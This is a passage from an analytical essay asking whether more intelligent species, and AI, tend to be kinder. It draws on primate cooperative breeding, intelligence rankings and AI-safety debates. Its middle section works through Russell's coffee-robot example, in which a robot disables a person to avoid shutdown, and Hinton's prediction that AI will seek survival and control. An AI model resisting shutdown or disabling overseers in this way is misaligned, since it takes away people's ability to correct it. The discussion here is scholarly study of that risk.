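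They mention fairness only briefly, as one of the values that people expect an AI to adopt because cheats lose trading partners. The repeated game from the previous section shows how their reasoning would apply. A purely selfish player whose partner retaliates will cooperate when the chance of another round is at least ½. If that chance is 0.4, cooperating is worth 3/0.6 = 5 points and cheating is worth 5 + 0.4/0.6, or about 5.7, so the selfish player cheats. A player who dislikes cheating enough to give up one point to avoid it would still cooperate. Both players cooperate when cheating is unprofitable, so their behaviour then doesn't show which of them is purely selfish.

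Bostrom describes a case in which an agent could come to value fairness as more than a means. If others can inspect an agent's goals and won't make deals with one that might break its word, the agent could gain by making promise-keeping one of its final goals. But this depends on others being able to check its goals, and on the agent needing to deal with them.

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares start from almost the same guess about empathy as Sutskever, that people model others with the machinery of their own feelings, but they reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that evolution could take this shortcut because our primate ancestors had brains much like the ones they needed to predict. We don't perfectly separate our own feelings from the ones we imagine, so we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. An AI has no toes and doesn't begin with a human-like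 brain, so it must learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself. They compare this with a robot arm, which doesn't need blood even though human arms do.

It is disputed whether empathy comes so easily even to brains. *Against empathy-by-default* disputes AI researcher Beren Millidge's 2023 claim that feeling others' emotions as one's own is a natural result of how mammals learn, and needed no special evolution. It gives the example of tofu and feta, which can look alike on a plate, though a person who likes only feta soon learns not to expect tofu to taste good. In the same way, a brain could learn that only burns to its own body cause it pain. If that is right, shared feeling would fade with experience unless something else maintained it.

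The contrast with humans is less clear for language models than for machines that learn about people from outside. A language model learns to continue human writing, so it has to predict what frightened or grieving people will say, and it also produces its own answers by predicting text. Its model of human feeling might therefore influence its behaviour more than the comparison with a robot arm suggests.

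### Whether a learner needs curiosity first

A commenter on Soares's essay objects that a superintelligence may be able to plan useful exploration, but it must first become superintelligent. A beginner doesn't know that the soil has a 5% chance of yielding 40. An urge to investigate would help it gather experience that it could later use in its calculations.

The history of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, supports this objection. When rewards are rare, a program acting at random may never reach one, so since the early 1990s researchers have tried adding a "curiosity" bonus, an extra reward for meeting something the program failed to predict. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI used a related bonus for unfamiliar scenes to beat the average human score in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which players must complete a long series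 of steps before they score. But a program rewarded for surprise may stay in front of a screen of random static, which it can never predict or learn from.

A curiosity drive can help a learner, but the rewards used in training don't determine the trained system's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop its own instincts about what to investigate. They expect these instincts to differ from human curiosity, and think the AI might replace them with something more efficient if it could.

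In another comment on Soares's essay, the writer Gwern lists the conditions under which a curiosity drive is worth having. The environment must be unpredictable enough to offer something new, but not so unpredictable that nothing learned stays useful. The learner must be able to use what it discovers, remember it, and live long enough for the benefits to outweigh the effort of learning. He says this is why plants are never curious and why the young are more curious than the old.

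Many machines don't share the limits that make curiosity useful to animals. A kitten has to practise pouncing because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into its head. Engineers could copy a trained robot cat's software into every new robot, and all the robots could pool their experience. They could also learn from the huge record of human exploration. Gwern describes a population of machines that explores well although none of them is curious. Each machine keeps acting on one theory until it succeeds or is destroyed, and the others learn from the result.

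This supports Soares's conclusion, but it also means that training could produce curiosity in a machine under the right conditions. It also suggests that memory, lifespan and a changeable environment may explain exploration in animals better than intelligence alone.

### From possible to likely

All this leaves open how likely any particular goal is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that Armstrong spends most of his paper arguing against the extreme view that *all* superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a few goals. His arguments could be right even if superintelligences had a looser tendency towards good goals.

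The essay also gives several reasons why such a tendency might exist. Nearly all developers want an AI that won't kill people, and building one may be no harder than building any other kind. Copying evolved brains may be the easiest route to general intelligence. Or it may be impossible to model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. A commenter cites the researcher Ben Garfinkel's comparison with cars, which is that they could in principle have any goals, but we can infer almost nothing from this about the cars people will make.

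Defenders reply that the thesis was meant as only part of the case for worrying about AI. Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, calls it "one little ingredient" in the comments. He thinks the case also needs evidence that training often produces unintended goals, along with Bostrom's argument that agents with very different final goals would all have reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. Bostrom writes in a footnote that a combination of intelligence and goals may be possible without being easy to build. The thesis doesn't establish how likely disaster is, as critics point out, but defenders are right that it counters the claim that intelligence guarantees good behaviour.

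*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) disputes the practical claim on different grounds. Drawing on the philosopher Nick Land, the essay accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality, but argues that competition would favour agents that value intelligence for its own sake. A paperclip maximizer would have to keep translating "paperclip" into new terms as its understanding of physics changed, and guard that goal against every revision, while its rivals pursued greater ability. Human motives have also changed as people learned more. For example, an urge to explore the next valley has led people to map the radiation left from the early universe.

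The essay doesn't estimate how large the paperclip maximizer's disadvantage would be, and keeping a definition of a paperclip up to date might take very little of a superintelligence's capacity. An AI could also defeat its rivals before the disadvantage mattered. The essay argues that staying in control of the future would still require great intelligence, but this shows only that the AI would need intelligence, not that it would value intelligence as an end. A commenter points to ants, which thrive without much intelligence, and suggests that swarms of simple, fast-copying programs might outcompete brilliant ones. Another replies that ants aren't competing with humans for control of the future. If the essay is right, intelligence and goals are connected, but the connection doesn't protect humans.

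### The version that animals could challenge

A correlation between intelligence and kindness across species would count against the strongest reading of the orthogonality thesis, that we can infer nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence. It would be much weaker evidence against Bostrom's own position, because he already expects evolved social creatures to have cooperative motives.

To challenge him, researchers would need to compare species that differ in intelligence but have similar social lives and parental care. If the more intelligent species were still kinder, group living and parental care could not explain the difference, and intelligence would become a more plausible cause. A clever animal that lives mostly alone and never raises its young would be especially informative, because neither factor could explain any concern it showed for others.

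## The view that care and group life shape motives

Marmosets often offer food to companions that haven't asked for it, but chimpanzees, which have much larger brains, seldom do. Many biologists trace this difference to the way the two species raise their young. They think kind motives evolve where animals depend on one another, especially for help with offspring, whether the species is clever or simple.

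### How shared care could lead to concern for others

The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy and the primatologists Judith Burkart and Carel van Schaik developed this idea into the cooperative breeding hypothesis, which starts with mothers who need help. Marmosets and tamarins, for example, usually bear twins, as often as twice a year, and the pair can weigh a fifth as much as their mother. In Natural History's *Meet the Alloparents*, Hrdy explains that a mother who can leave her young with others saves energy, eats better and avoids danger. She can also breed again sooner, and more of her young survive.

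The helpers must gain something too, or natural selection would not favour helping. Full siblings share on average half of their genes through common descent, as parents and children do. An extra surviving sibling therefore spreads an animal's genes as much as an extra offspring of its own. If a young marmoset's help saves two siblings but leaves it with one fewer offspring, more copies of its genes survive than if it had not helped. Helpers that offer food before the babies beg may save more of them, so selection could favour a wish to help unasked.

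But some helpers are not relatives. Hrdy describes a proposal by the ornithologists David Ligon and Brent Burt for how such care could begin. Parents of helpless, slow-growing young evolve a strong response to a baby's signals of need. Grown offspring with a reason to stay at home, such as a territory they might inherit, see and hear those signals and respond too. This fits the finding that cooperative breeding is three times more likely to evolve where the young are born helpless. The response can also extend to other species. A Jack Russell terrier belonging to Hrdy's neighbour chased away a mother cat and then nursed her kittens.

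In marmosets, the wish to help also extends to adults. *Cooperative Breeding and Human Cognitive Evolution* (Burkart, Hrdy and van Schaik, 2009) describes experiments in which marmosets gave food to others that had not begged and could not repay them. The givers got nothing and were as generous to unrelated animals as to relatives. Similar experiments found no such generosity in chimpanzees or macaques, whose mothers do nearly all the infant care. Capuchin monkeys, which share some care, were in between.

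Capuchins and squirrel monkeys did better than marmosets and tamarins on tasks that did not involve other animals, so capuchins were more capable in one respect but less generous. The evidence was thin, though, because researchers had tested few species, often by different methods, and the results for tamarins conflicted. Melis and colleagues have since found that chimpanzees do help others get food, though mostly reactively.

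Depending on others for care can also favour coercion as well as generosity, even within one species. Hrdy reports that low-ranking female meerkats, wolves and wild dogs sometimes produce milk for the dominant female's pups, which may be a condition of staying in the group. The dominant female might kill any pups of their own. Some dominant marmosets kill their own daughters' infants.

### Adding care to an ape's mind

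Shared care of young does not require much intelligence. It has evolved many times and occurs in insects, about 9% of bird species and perhaps 3% of mammals. Burkart and colleagues see no reason in principle why cooperative breeders should need to be smarter than other animals. They think humans became unusual because shared care arose in an ape that was already clever.

They argue through a thought experiment about apes that use tools, can plan a little and have some idea of what others see and intend. Like chimpanzees, these apes use that understanding mainly to compete. Then mothers begin to let others carry and feed their infants, which Hrdy suggests may have started about 1.8 million years ago. Over many generations, the apes evolve a wish to help and start to use their existing abilities for one another's benefit.

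Teaching, for example, requires noticing that a youngster doesn't know something and wanting to help it learn. Apes that have learned simple language systems use them mostly to ask for things, whereas small children also use words to tell people things. Burkart and colleagues argue that the wish to help led to *shared intentionality*, the ability and desire to pursue goals together, and that this made possible language and a culture that builds on earlier discoveries. Help with feeding the young may also have let mothers raise offspring with larger brains.

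If this is right, Goertzel partly reverses cause and effect when he compares humans with other mammals, because concern for others helped produce human intelligence. But humans are only one lineage, so stronger evidence has to come from other animals in which shared care evolved separately.

### The drive to dominate

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun make a similar argument about the desire for power in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They say that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together among our primate ancestors, whose intelligence helped them gain rank and reproduce. But they argue that intelligence does not create this drive "any more than horns do". AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so Zador and LeCun see no reason for them to want to rule.

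They suggest we might see this more easily if we had descended from orangutans or elephants. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. Orangutans are largely solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun put the point more strongly in a public discussion of the essay, citing orangutans as non-social animals that lack "domination behavior".

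The essay itself is more careful. Zador and LeCun write that male orangutans sometimes fight over females, and that male elephants live in looser groups than females and often fight for dominance. These examples support the claim that intelligence alone doesn't produce a wish to dominate, but they don't show that group life produces it, since the less social sex among elephants fights more. Competition for mates explains the examples better, and Zador and LeCun say that dominance-seeking correlates more closely with testosterone than with intelligence.

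On this view, a machine with no history of raising young, competing for mates or living in a group would have neither an animal's kindness nor its desire to dominate. That describes a chess program better than a language model, which learns from text written by people who have both motives.

### Seeking power as a means

The main objection is that a machine could seek power without any drive to dominate, because power helps with almost any goal. Stuart Russell made this objection in the same discussion, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee.

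Suppose the robot values delivering the coffee at 1, and there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves that person alone, its expected score is 0.99. If it can disable the person without any risk or loss of score, its expected score is 1, so it does. It doesn't need hatred, ambition or fear of death to make this choice. The same holds however small the chance of being switched off, as long as it isn't zero.

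LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would leave out safeguards. In this example, a penalty of 0.05 for disabling a person would be enough, because the robot would then expect 0.95 for disabling the person and 0.99 for leaving them alone. But if the chance of being switched off rose to 10%, leaving the person alone would be worth only 0.90, and the robot would again disable them. The penalty must outweigh whatever the robot could gain, and it must cover every harmful method the robot might find.

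Zador added that attacking people is risky because they may fight back. If we ignore the penalty, the robot gains by attacking only when the attack is less likely to fail than the robot is to be switched off. This risk would restrain a weak robot more than a powerful one, whose attacks would rarely fail.

LeCun also argued that goals adopted as a means to other goals are much weaker drives than built-in ones, citing orangutans' lack of interest in domination as evidence. Orangutans do show that an intelligent animal need not spend its life seeking power. But they are solitary and feed mostly on scattered fruit, so they may have little to gain from controlling others. A machine with a large task might gain a great deal from it.

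Much of the disagreement is about whether people will notice and correct a bad objective in time. Russell pointed out that Facebook had once designed its system to maximize clicks. LeCun answered that the company had changed the objective when problems appeared, as engineers do with any technology. Such correction works only while people can still change the system, which the coffee robot has a reason to prevent.

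### Building care into machines

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicts that clever AI agents will quickly acquire two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). He doubts that people can keep such machines submissive, so he wants developers to make them care about humans as a mother cares about her baby. He says a baby's control over its mother is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

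He also answers the worry that a superintelligent AI might rewrite its own code to remove the instinct. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre…?* (2026), he told the Starmus festival in October 2026 that a mother may want to sleep when her baby cries, but she would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. This is Bostrom's argument that agents protect their goals, with care as the goal. It works only if the machine already cares about the right beings before it can resist changes to that care.

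Hinton does not claim to know how to do this. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother* reports that at a Toronto conference he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far". Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, questions whether a maternal instinct exists even in humans, since many women do not bond with their baby at once and often learn to do so over time. That is a good objection to the idea that engineers could copy a ready-made instinct, but Hinton's proposal doesn't depend on care being specific to mothers or complete at birth. Burkart and colleagues report that adult male marmosets are motivated to care for any infant, related or not.

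A more serious difficulty is that a mother usually cares only for her own young. Humans would not be the machine's offspring, so its care would have to extend to another species, as the terrier's did. Parents also overrule their children, and a machine that loved humanity might decide that people should not make important choices for themselves.

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own. In The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he recommends systems that can act only to achieve the goals people give them, within built-in limits. These would include empathy, obedience to humans and many simple rules, such as not running people over. He compares the limits to animal instincts and notes that parental care often extends to helpless creatures of other species. LeCun wants to build in obedience,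 but Hinton expects that to fail.

Others have looked for a broader set of animal motives to use in AI. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, accept the orthogonality thesis and conclude that engineers must supply the right values. They describe human values as a combination of mammalian values, human cognition and thousands of years of culture. For the mammalian part, they use seven emotional systems that the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven list as common to mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play.

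They propose that an AI should learn what people value by watching what they do, with these systems as its first guess. They mention a household robot that sees a family's pet as a nutritious meal. Suppose such a robot thinks it equally likely that a family keeps its cat for company or for food, and that people are twice as likely to stroke a cat they keep for company. It must see the family stroke the cat seven times before it is 99% sure that the cat is a companion. If it knows enough about mammalian attachment to start with odds of 9 to 1 that the cat is a companion, it needs to see only four. A wrong first guess would slow its learning.

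A machine can use Panksepp's list to understand people without having those emotions itself. But Sarma and Hay also imagine an AI built around a core of mammalian goals, and its designers would have to decide what to do about rage and fear. The science behind such a design may be unreliable. In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018) write that a key obstacle is doubt about whether findings in biology and psychology can be reproduced, and they call for a joint effort to repeat important studies.

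Steven Byrnes wants to find out how the human brain produces such motives. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The learning part, which includes the cortex, starts without knowledge of the world. The steering part, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains reactions specified by genes. He places the innate sources of compassion, friendship and spite there.

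It is unclear how an inborn drive can respond to an idea such as "my friend is sad". Genes cannot specify in advance which pattern of brain activity will come to mean this, because each brain forms the idea through its own experience. Sutskever found a similar puzzle mysterious. Byrnes argues in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* that working out how inborn drives respond to learned ideas is one possible route to safe AI.

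Byrnes's own theory suggests that engineers would have to be selective about what they copy. *Social drives 1* attributes both compassion and spite to a single circuit, whose rewards include sympathy, approval and pleasure in another's misfortune. Copying the whole circuit could therefore make a machine cruel as well as kind. In a comment on *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes says that the desire to dominate comes mainly from a different social drive, which may be strong in some sociopaths even though they feel little sympathy or need for approval. If so, engineers might be able to leave that drive out. He does not claim that a machine motivated by approval would be safe.

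### What the view predicts about animals

If shared care produces the wish to help, then among species that share care to the same degree, the more intelligent ones should be only slightly more helpful, if at all. A phylogenetic regression that included both shared care and intelligence should show that care predicts unasked helping and that intelligence barely improves the prediction. It would count against the view if the more intelligent species in a group of cooperative breeders were consistently more generous, or if members of a species often helped unasked even though mothers raised their young alone and members did not otherwise depend on one another.

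The prediction is about the wish to help rather than skill at helping, so researchers need a simple task such as the group service test. They also need to decide in advance which kinds of dependence count. Marmosets share the work of caring for infants, watching for predators and defending the group, and wild dogs feed adults that cannot hunt. If defenders of the view could wait for the results and then choose the form of group life that best fitted each species, almost no result would count against the view.

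## Whether species can be ranked by general intelligence

To find out whether shared care or intelligence better predicts helping, a researcher has to score each species on both. Observers can measure care fairly directly, by recording how much of the carrying and feeding is done by animals other than the mother. An intelligence score is harder to justify, because it assumes that a species which is good at one kind of problem tends to be good at others. If a species could be very good at finding hidden food and bad at everything else, it would be unclear what "more intelligent species are kinder" meant.

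### How a common factor comes out of many tests

People who do well on one mental test usually do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman explained this by a common factor, *g*. Researchers often look for such a factor with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that best captures the differences between individuals. A test's "loading" is its correlation with that sum.

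If every pair of *k* tests correlates at *r*, the first component accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the total variance. With five tests, this is 20% if they are uncorrelated and 68% if they correlate at 0.6. So a first component that accounts for 30% of the variance may reflect only weak correlations between the tests.

*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) distinguishes *g*, a factor found by comparing individuals of one species, from *G*, a factor found by comparing species. Either can exist without the other. Suppose lemurs can only remember places, monkeys can also open nuts, and apes can do both and deceive each other. Apes then outperform monkeys overall and monkeys outperform lemurs, which produces a *G*. But each skill might depend on separate brain machinery, and monkeys that are better at opening nuts might be no better at remembering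 places, so there would be no *g*. Burkart and colleagues think this is unlikely for real primates, partly because separate machinery would arguably give no reason to expect a link between *G* and brain size. But a species with more kinds of machinery might also need a bigger brain.

The argument from animals to AI depends on *G*. Finding *g* in mice and in pigeons would show that some members of each species are cleverer than others, but not whether mice are cleverer than pigeons. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that a *g* factor describes the population that researchers sampled and doesn't measure how general any one agent's abilities are.

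### Differences between individuals of one species

The best evidence for *g* in animals comes from mice. In most of the mouse studies that Burkart and colleagues review, *g* accounts for roughly 30 to 40% of the variance in performance on tasks such as running mazes, telling smells apart and learning to avoid danger. Mice that scored high on *g* were also better at reasoning by exclusion, or working out what a new item stands for by ruling out the familiar ones. One study of 43 mice found that *g* did not merely reflect fear, fitness or sharp senses.

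The evidence from primates is more mixed. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) found a common factor in the scores of 22 cotton-top tamarins on 11 tests. Herrmann and colleagues gave 15 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and found two factors. Hopkins and colleagues gave 13 similar tasks to 99 chimpanzees and found a single factor, and found it again when they retested 86 of the animals two years later.

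Statistical choices explain part of this disagreement. Herrmann's team assigned each task to a category in advance, whereas Hopkins's team grouped tasks based on the scores. Even the Hopkins data can seem to lack a general factor if analysts "rotate" the components, a common step that makes clusters of related tests easier to see. Herrmann's team also found no single factor in 105 young children, although *g* is well established in humans. Their tasks may have been a poor way to detect it, perhaps because some were social tasks that human intelligence tests usually leave out.

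In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) averaged 555 correlations between pairs of abilities instead of using factors. The average was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). At that level, scores on one task account for only about 3% of the variation in scores on another. They call this relatively weak support for general intelligence.

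Their result is compatible with the mouse studies. If six tests all correlate at 0.185, the first component explains 32% of the variance, which is within the range that mouse researchers count as evidence for *g*. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, notes the same pattern in three earlier studies with 15 pairs of tasks each. In those studies, 6, 8 and 12 of the correlations were below 0.25, and researchers still explained the results by a single factor.

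Poirier's average may understate the true correlations, because animal tests are noisy. If half the variation in every test were luck, a true correlation of 0.37 would show up as 0.185. Many species could therefore have moderate general intelligence, but this doesn't show that they do.

Newer studies haven't settled the matter. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, built a test battery for pigeons and also report a common structure in the results. Aellen and colleagues found no general factor in the cleaner fish, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish. Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf (2023), in *Do Cleaner Fish (Labroides dimidiatus) Have General Cognitive Ability?*, reanalysed the same data and reported one. According to Peñaherrera-Aguirre (2024), this factor accounts for 19% of the variance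 across four tasks, and a factor from an extended version of Poirier's data on 12 kinds of animal accounts for 30%. The fish result implies correlations of about 0.19 at most, much like Poirier's average. Part of the dispute is therefore about how weak the correlations can be before "general intelligence" becomes a misleading name.

### Primate species compared

The evidence for *G* is stronger, at least among primates. *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (Reader, Hager and Laland, 2011) searched more than 4,000 articles from a 75-year period and counted reports of each species inventing new behaviours, learning from others, using tools, and extracting hidden food such as nuts or grubs. It added published counts of tactical deception, and adjusted the figures for how much scientists had written about each species.

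Across 62 species, all ten correlations between the five measures were positive, with an average of about 0.6. A single component explained 65% of the variance. Shared ancestry could have produced this result, so the researchers repeated the analysis with independent contrasts, Felsenstein's method of comparing differences between relatives. They still found a single component, which explained 53% of the variance. They also found one when they left out the great apes, whose behaviour observers might be especially willing to call clever.

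Laboratory tests support the same conclusion. As Burkart and colleagues report, Deaner and colleagues (2006) combined published results for 24 species or groups of related species on nine kinds of test, including detours, tool use and learning a rule that then reverses. A single factor predicted 85% of the species rankings correctly, and the great apes ranked highest. Reader and colleagues compared these scores with their own for the 18 groups that had both. The two sets shared 36% of their variance, or 23% after allowing for ancestry. This overlap is good evidence that both measure something in common, but it is too small to support a precise ranking.

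The ranking is coarse. On Reader and colleagues' scale, apes average 1.55, Old World monkeys (those of Africa and Asia) −0.02, New World monkeys −0.26, and lemurs and their relatives −0.48. Apes are clearly ahead, but the other three averages do not differ significantly. High scores apparently evolved at least four times, in apes, baboons, macaques and capuchins, rather than rising steadily toward humans. Having several separate increases to examine helps in testing whether intelligence affects motives.

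The intelligence score includes deception, so using it to test whether intelligent species deceive more would produce a link partly because of how the score is defined. The score also includes learning from others, which may be easier for animals that tolerate company. A fair test of social motives would need a score based only on non-social tasks.

Direct comparisons of monkeys with apes give less support to the ranking. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave 13 long-tailed macaques and 5 olive baboons the 16 tasks that Herrmann's team had designed for apes and children. The monkeys did about as well as the apes overall. Chimpanzees beat the macaques only in spatial understanding and tool use, and in none of the social tasks. The study is small, and macaques and baboons are among the monkeys that Reader and colleagues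 would expect to do well. Still, the result would be surprising if apes were much more intelligent than monkeys in every domain.

Amici and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind?*, analysed the individual scores of 99 animals from seven primate species on 17 tasks. Neither *g* nor *G* explained the results well. Burkart and colleagues answer that individual scores are noisier than species averages. In a memory experiment, for example, marmosets and squirrel monkeys forgot at the expected rate on average, but several individuals did not. They add that four of the seven species were great apes, whose differences in *G* may be too small to detect alongside differences in their special skills. Both points are reasonable, but they mean that *G* is of little use for ranking similar species.

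In *General intelligence is a source of individual differences between species*, Woodley of Menie, Fernandes and colleagues replied to the 2017 article with what they call an empirical solution to the conflict. Other commentators doubted the concept of general intelligence. Some asked whether test batteries mainly measure the ability to learn simple associations, and others denied that general intelligence helps explain how minds evolved.

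### Tests made for humans

Juliane Bräuer, Natalie Uomini and their colleagues reject a single scale of intelligence in *There Is Not "One Cognition"* (2020), a review of 40 years of research. According to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *More Than One Cognition*, they object that psychologists judge animals by how closely their skills match those of humans, and assume that those skills occur together. Chimpanzees, dogs and New Caledonian crows are each very good in one area but poor in others that supposedly accompany it. Some animals also outperform humans at navigating, recognising patterns or waiting for a larger reward.

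A test can favour some species over others in many ways. The monkeys in Göttingen had to poke a finger through a hole to choose a cup, which suits a primate better than a dog or a crow. A test with coloured cups suits animals that rely on sight, while a dog might do better by smell. Most tests use food as a reward, so a hungry or greedy animal tries harder. In social tasks, animals have to read a human's gestures, while children read those of their own species. Schmitt and colleagues could not look the monkeys in the eye for comparison trials, because monkeys take a direct stare as a threat. They add that earlier studies often compared highly trained apes with monkeys that had never taken a test.

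Such biases can hide a real *G* or create a false one. If every test rewards calmness around humans and new equipment, the calmest species will do well on all of them and look generally intelligent. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* therefore treats the common factor it found in dogs as only a statistical construct until other evidence confirms what it measures. Researchers can check for this bias with experiments like those on mice, where animals with high *g* explore more, but anxiety-reducing drugs increased exploration without improving test performance. Nobody has run comparable checks across dozens of primate species.

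The biologist Anna Dornhaus thinks the search for one scale is misguided. In *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*, she argues that an animal's ability in one cognitive skill is a poor guide to its ability in others, because evolution fits each skill to its benefits and drawbacks in a particular way of life. Reed warblers can spot a cuckoo's egg that looks almost exactly like their own, but if it hatches, they fail to recognise the cuckoo chick, which looks nothing like theirs. This is probably because they spot so many of the eggs that recognising chicks would seldom help. Sticklebacks that live near lake bottoms are good at using landmarks, while those in open water, which has no reliable landmarks, are not.

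These cases are compatible with a common factor alongside special skills. They rule out only a mind that consists of general intelligence alone, which few researchers believe in. A component that explains 65% of the variance leaves 35% for everything else, and Reader and colleagues expect a mixture. Their data don't cover spatial memory, for instance, which might vary independently. But Dornhaus's examples show the danger of scoring a species on one or two tasks. A scientist who tested warblers only with eggs would rate them as much more intelligent than one who tested them only with chicks.

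### Brain size and neuron counts

Absolute brain size is the simplest brain measure to use in place of test scores. Deaner et al. (2007) found that it predicted primates' test performance better than measures that adjust for body size.

MacLean and colleagues (2014) extended the comparison to 36 species, including birds, rodents, dogs and elephants as well as many primates, with two tests of self-control. In one, animals first learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. They were then given a transparent tube, and had to go round to the end without first reaching straight for the food. In the other, the experimenter repeatedly hid food in one place, then moved it to a new place while the animal watched, and the animal had to resist searching the old one. Absolute brain size was again the best predictor of performance. But self-control is only one ability, and other tests of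 it rank species differently. In earlier work by Amici's team, spider monkeys beat gorillas, whose brains are several times as large. The team attributed this to spider monkeys living, like chimpanzees, in groups that keep splitting up and re-forming.

Birds are a harder problem for ranking species by absolute brain size. Kabadayi and colleagues (2016) found that ravens did as well as chimpanzees on the tube test, though a raven's brain weighs about 14 g and a chimpanzee's nearly 400 g. *Ravens Parallel Great Apes in Physical and Social Cognitive Skills* (Pika and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar match on a wider range of tests.

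Dividing brain weight by body weight is a way to allow for the extra brain a large body may need, but it favors small animals, which tend to have large brains for their size. A squirrel monkey's brain, for example, is a larger share of its body than a human's. Researchers therefore often compare a brain with the size they would expect for a body of that weight. The result depends on which species they use to set the expectation.

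A third approach is to count neurons. AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) explains that flight probably favoured small, tightly packed neurons in birds, so a small bird brain can hold as many neurons as a larger monkey brain. In mammals, most neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for controlling movement. In birds, most are in the forebrain, which is more involved in learning and planning. The table below illustrates this difference by comparing the squirrel monkey with the blue-and-yellow macaw, a South American parrot. The whole-brain counts come from AI Impacts. The brain weights and forebrain counts are rounded from Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2007) for primates and Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) for birds, and the shares of body weight assume typical adults.

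| Measure | Squirrel monkey | Blue-and-yellow macaw | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain weight | about 30 g | about 21 g | monkey |
| Brain as a share of body weight | about 4% | about 2% | monkey |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 3.2 billion | 3.1 billion | roughly equal |
| Neurons in the cortex or its bird counterpart | about 1.3 billion | about 1.9 billion | macaw |

The monkey is ahead, level or behind, depending on the measure. AI Impacts tried to settle such comparisons by asking 83 people to rate the intelligence of four animals from anonymous descriptions of their behaviour in the wild. The four were these two, plus another monkey and a parrot that each have about half as many neurons. Participants rated the two animals with more neurons as more intelligent, mainly because of their tool use, and favoured neither birds nor primates. This fits the idea that neuron counts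 matter more than brain size, but the evidence is weak because it relies on people's impressions of written descriptions and covers only four species.

The choice of measure can matter even among primates. Reader and colleagues compared their intelligence score with four measures of the brain. The score correlated with three of them, including the size of the neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain. It did not correlate with the fourth, which measures how much larger the neocortex is than expected from the size of the rest of the brain. They consider this measure unsatisfactory because the rest of the brain may have grown along with the neocortex. Even so, a researcher using only that measure would have concluded that brains and intelligence are unrelated.

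### How far the scale reaches

It is defensible to rank primates on a rough scale of general intelligence. Field reports and laboratory tests each yield a common factor, meaning that species that score high on one measure tend to score high on others. The results from the two sources agree moderately, and the factor remains after correcting for shared ancestry. The scale separates great apes from lemurs fairly reliably, but it can't be used to tell whether a macaque is more intelligent than a baboon. A study of primate motives that depended on such fine distinctions would be unconvincing.

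Birds may have their own scale of general intelligence. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* describes counts of bird behaviour in which a few groups account for most of the recorded tool use, as in primates. Reader and colleagues note that bird species that innovate more also tend to use tools more and have relatively larger forebrains. But the bird and primate scales have no common unit. Counts of published reports depend on how many people watch birds and what they think is worth recording, and few laboratory tests have been given to both birds and primates in the same form. There is even less evidence for insects and octopuses, and comparing an AI model with animals would raise the same difficulty.

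A crow may be highly intelligent for a bird, and an octopus for a mollusc, but we may not know whether either is more intelligent than a macaque. Researchers can still compare each with its relatives, such as crows with other songbirds that have a similar family life.

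## Cooperation and deception across species

Researchers can rank primates by intelligence more confidently than they can other animals, and they have also tested primates most widely for giving without being asked. In *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014) gave the group service test to 24 groups from 15 primate species, including humans. They then looked for traits that the generous species shared, and brain size was one of the candidates. This is probably the most direct test so far of whether more intelligent species are kinder.

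### How the primate test worked

The board ran on sloping rails, so it slid away as soon as an animal let go of the handle. In the trials that counted, the food lay more than two arms' lengths from the handle. To feed a companion, an animal had to leave the spot nearest the food and hold the board in place until another animal took the food.

Each group had five test sessions, which alternated with five control sessions with an empty bowl. A session consisted of 70 trials of this kind and 14 in which the puller could reach the food itself, to check whether the animals still wanted the food and were paying attention. A species' score was the percentage of food that its members delivered in the last two test sessions, after 210 trials in which to learn that pulling brought them nothing. Deliveries by animals that failed the empty-bowl control did not count.

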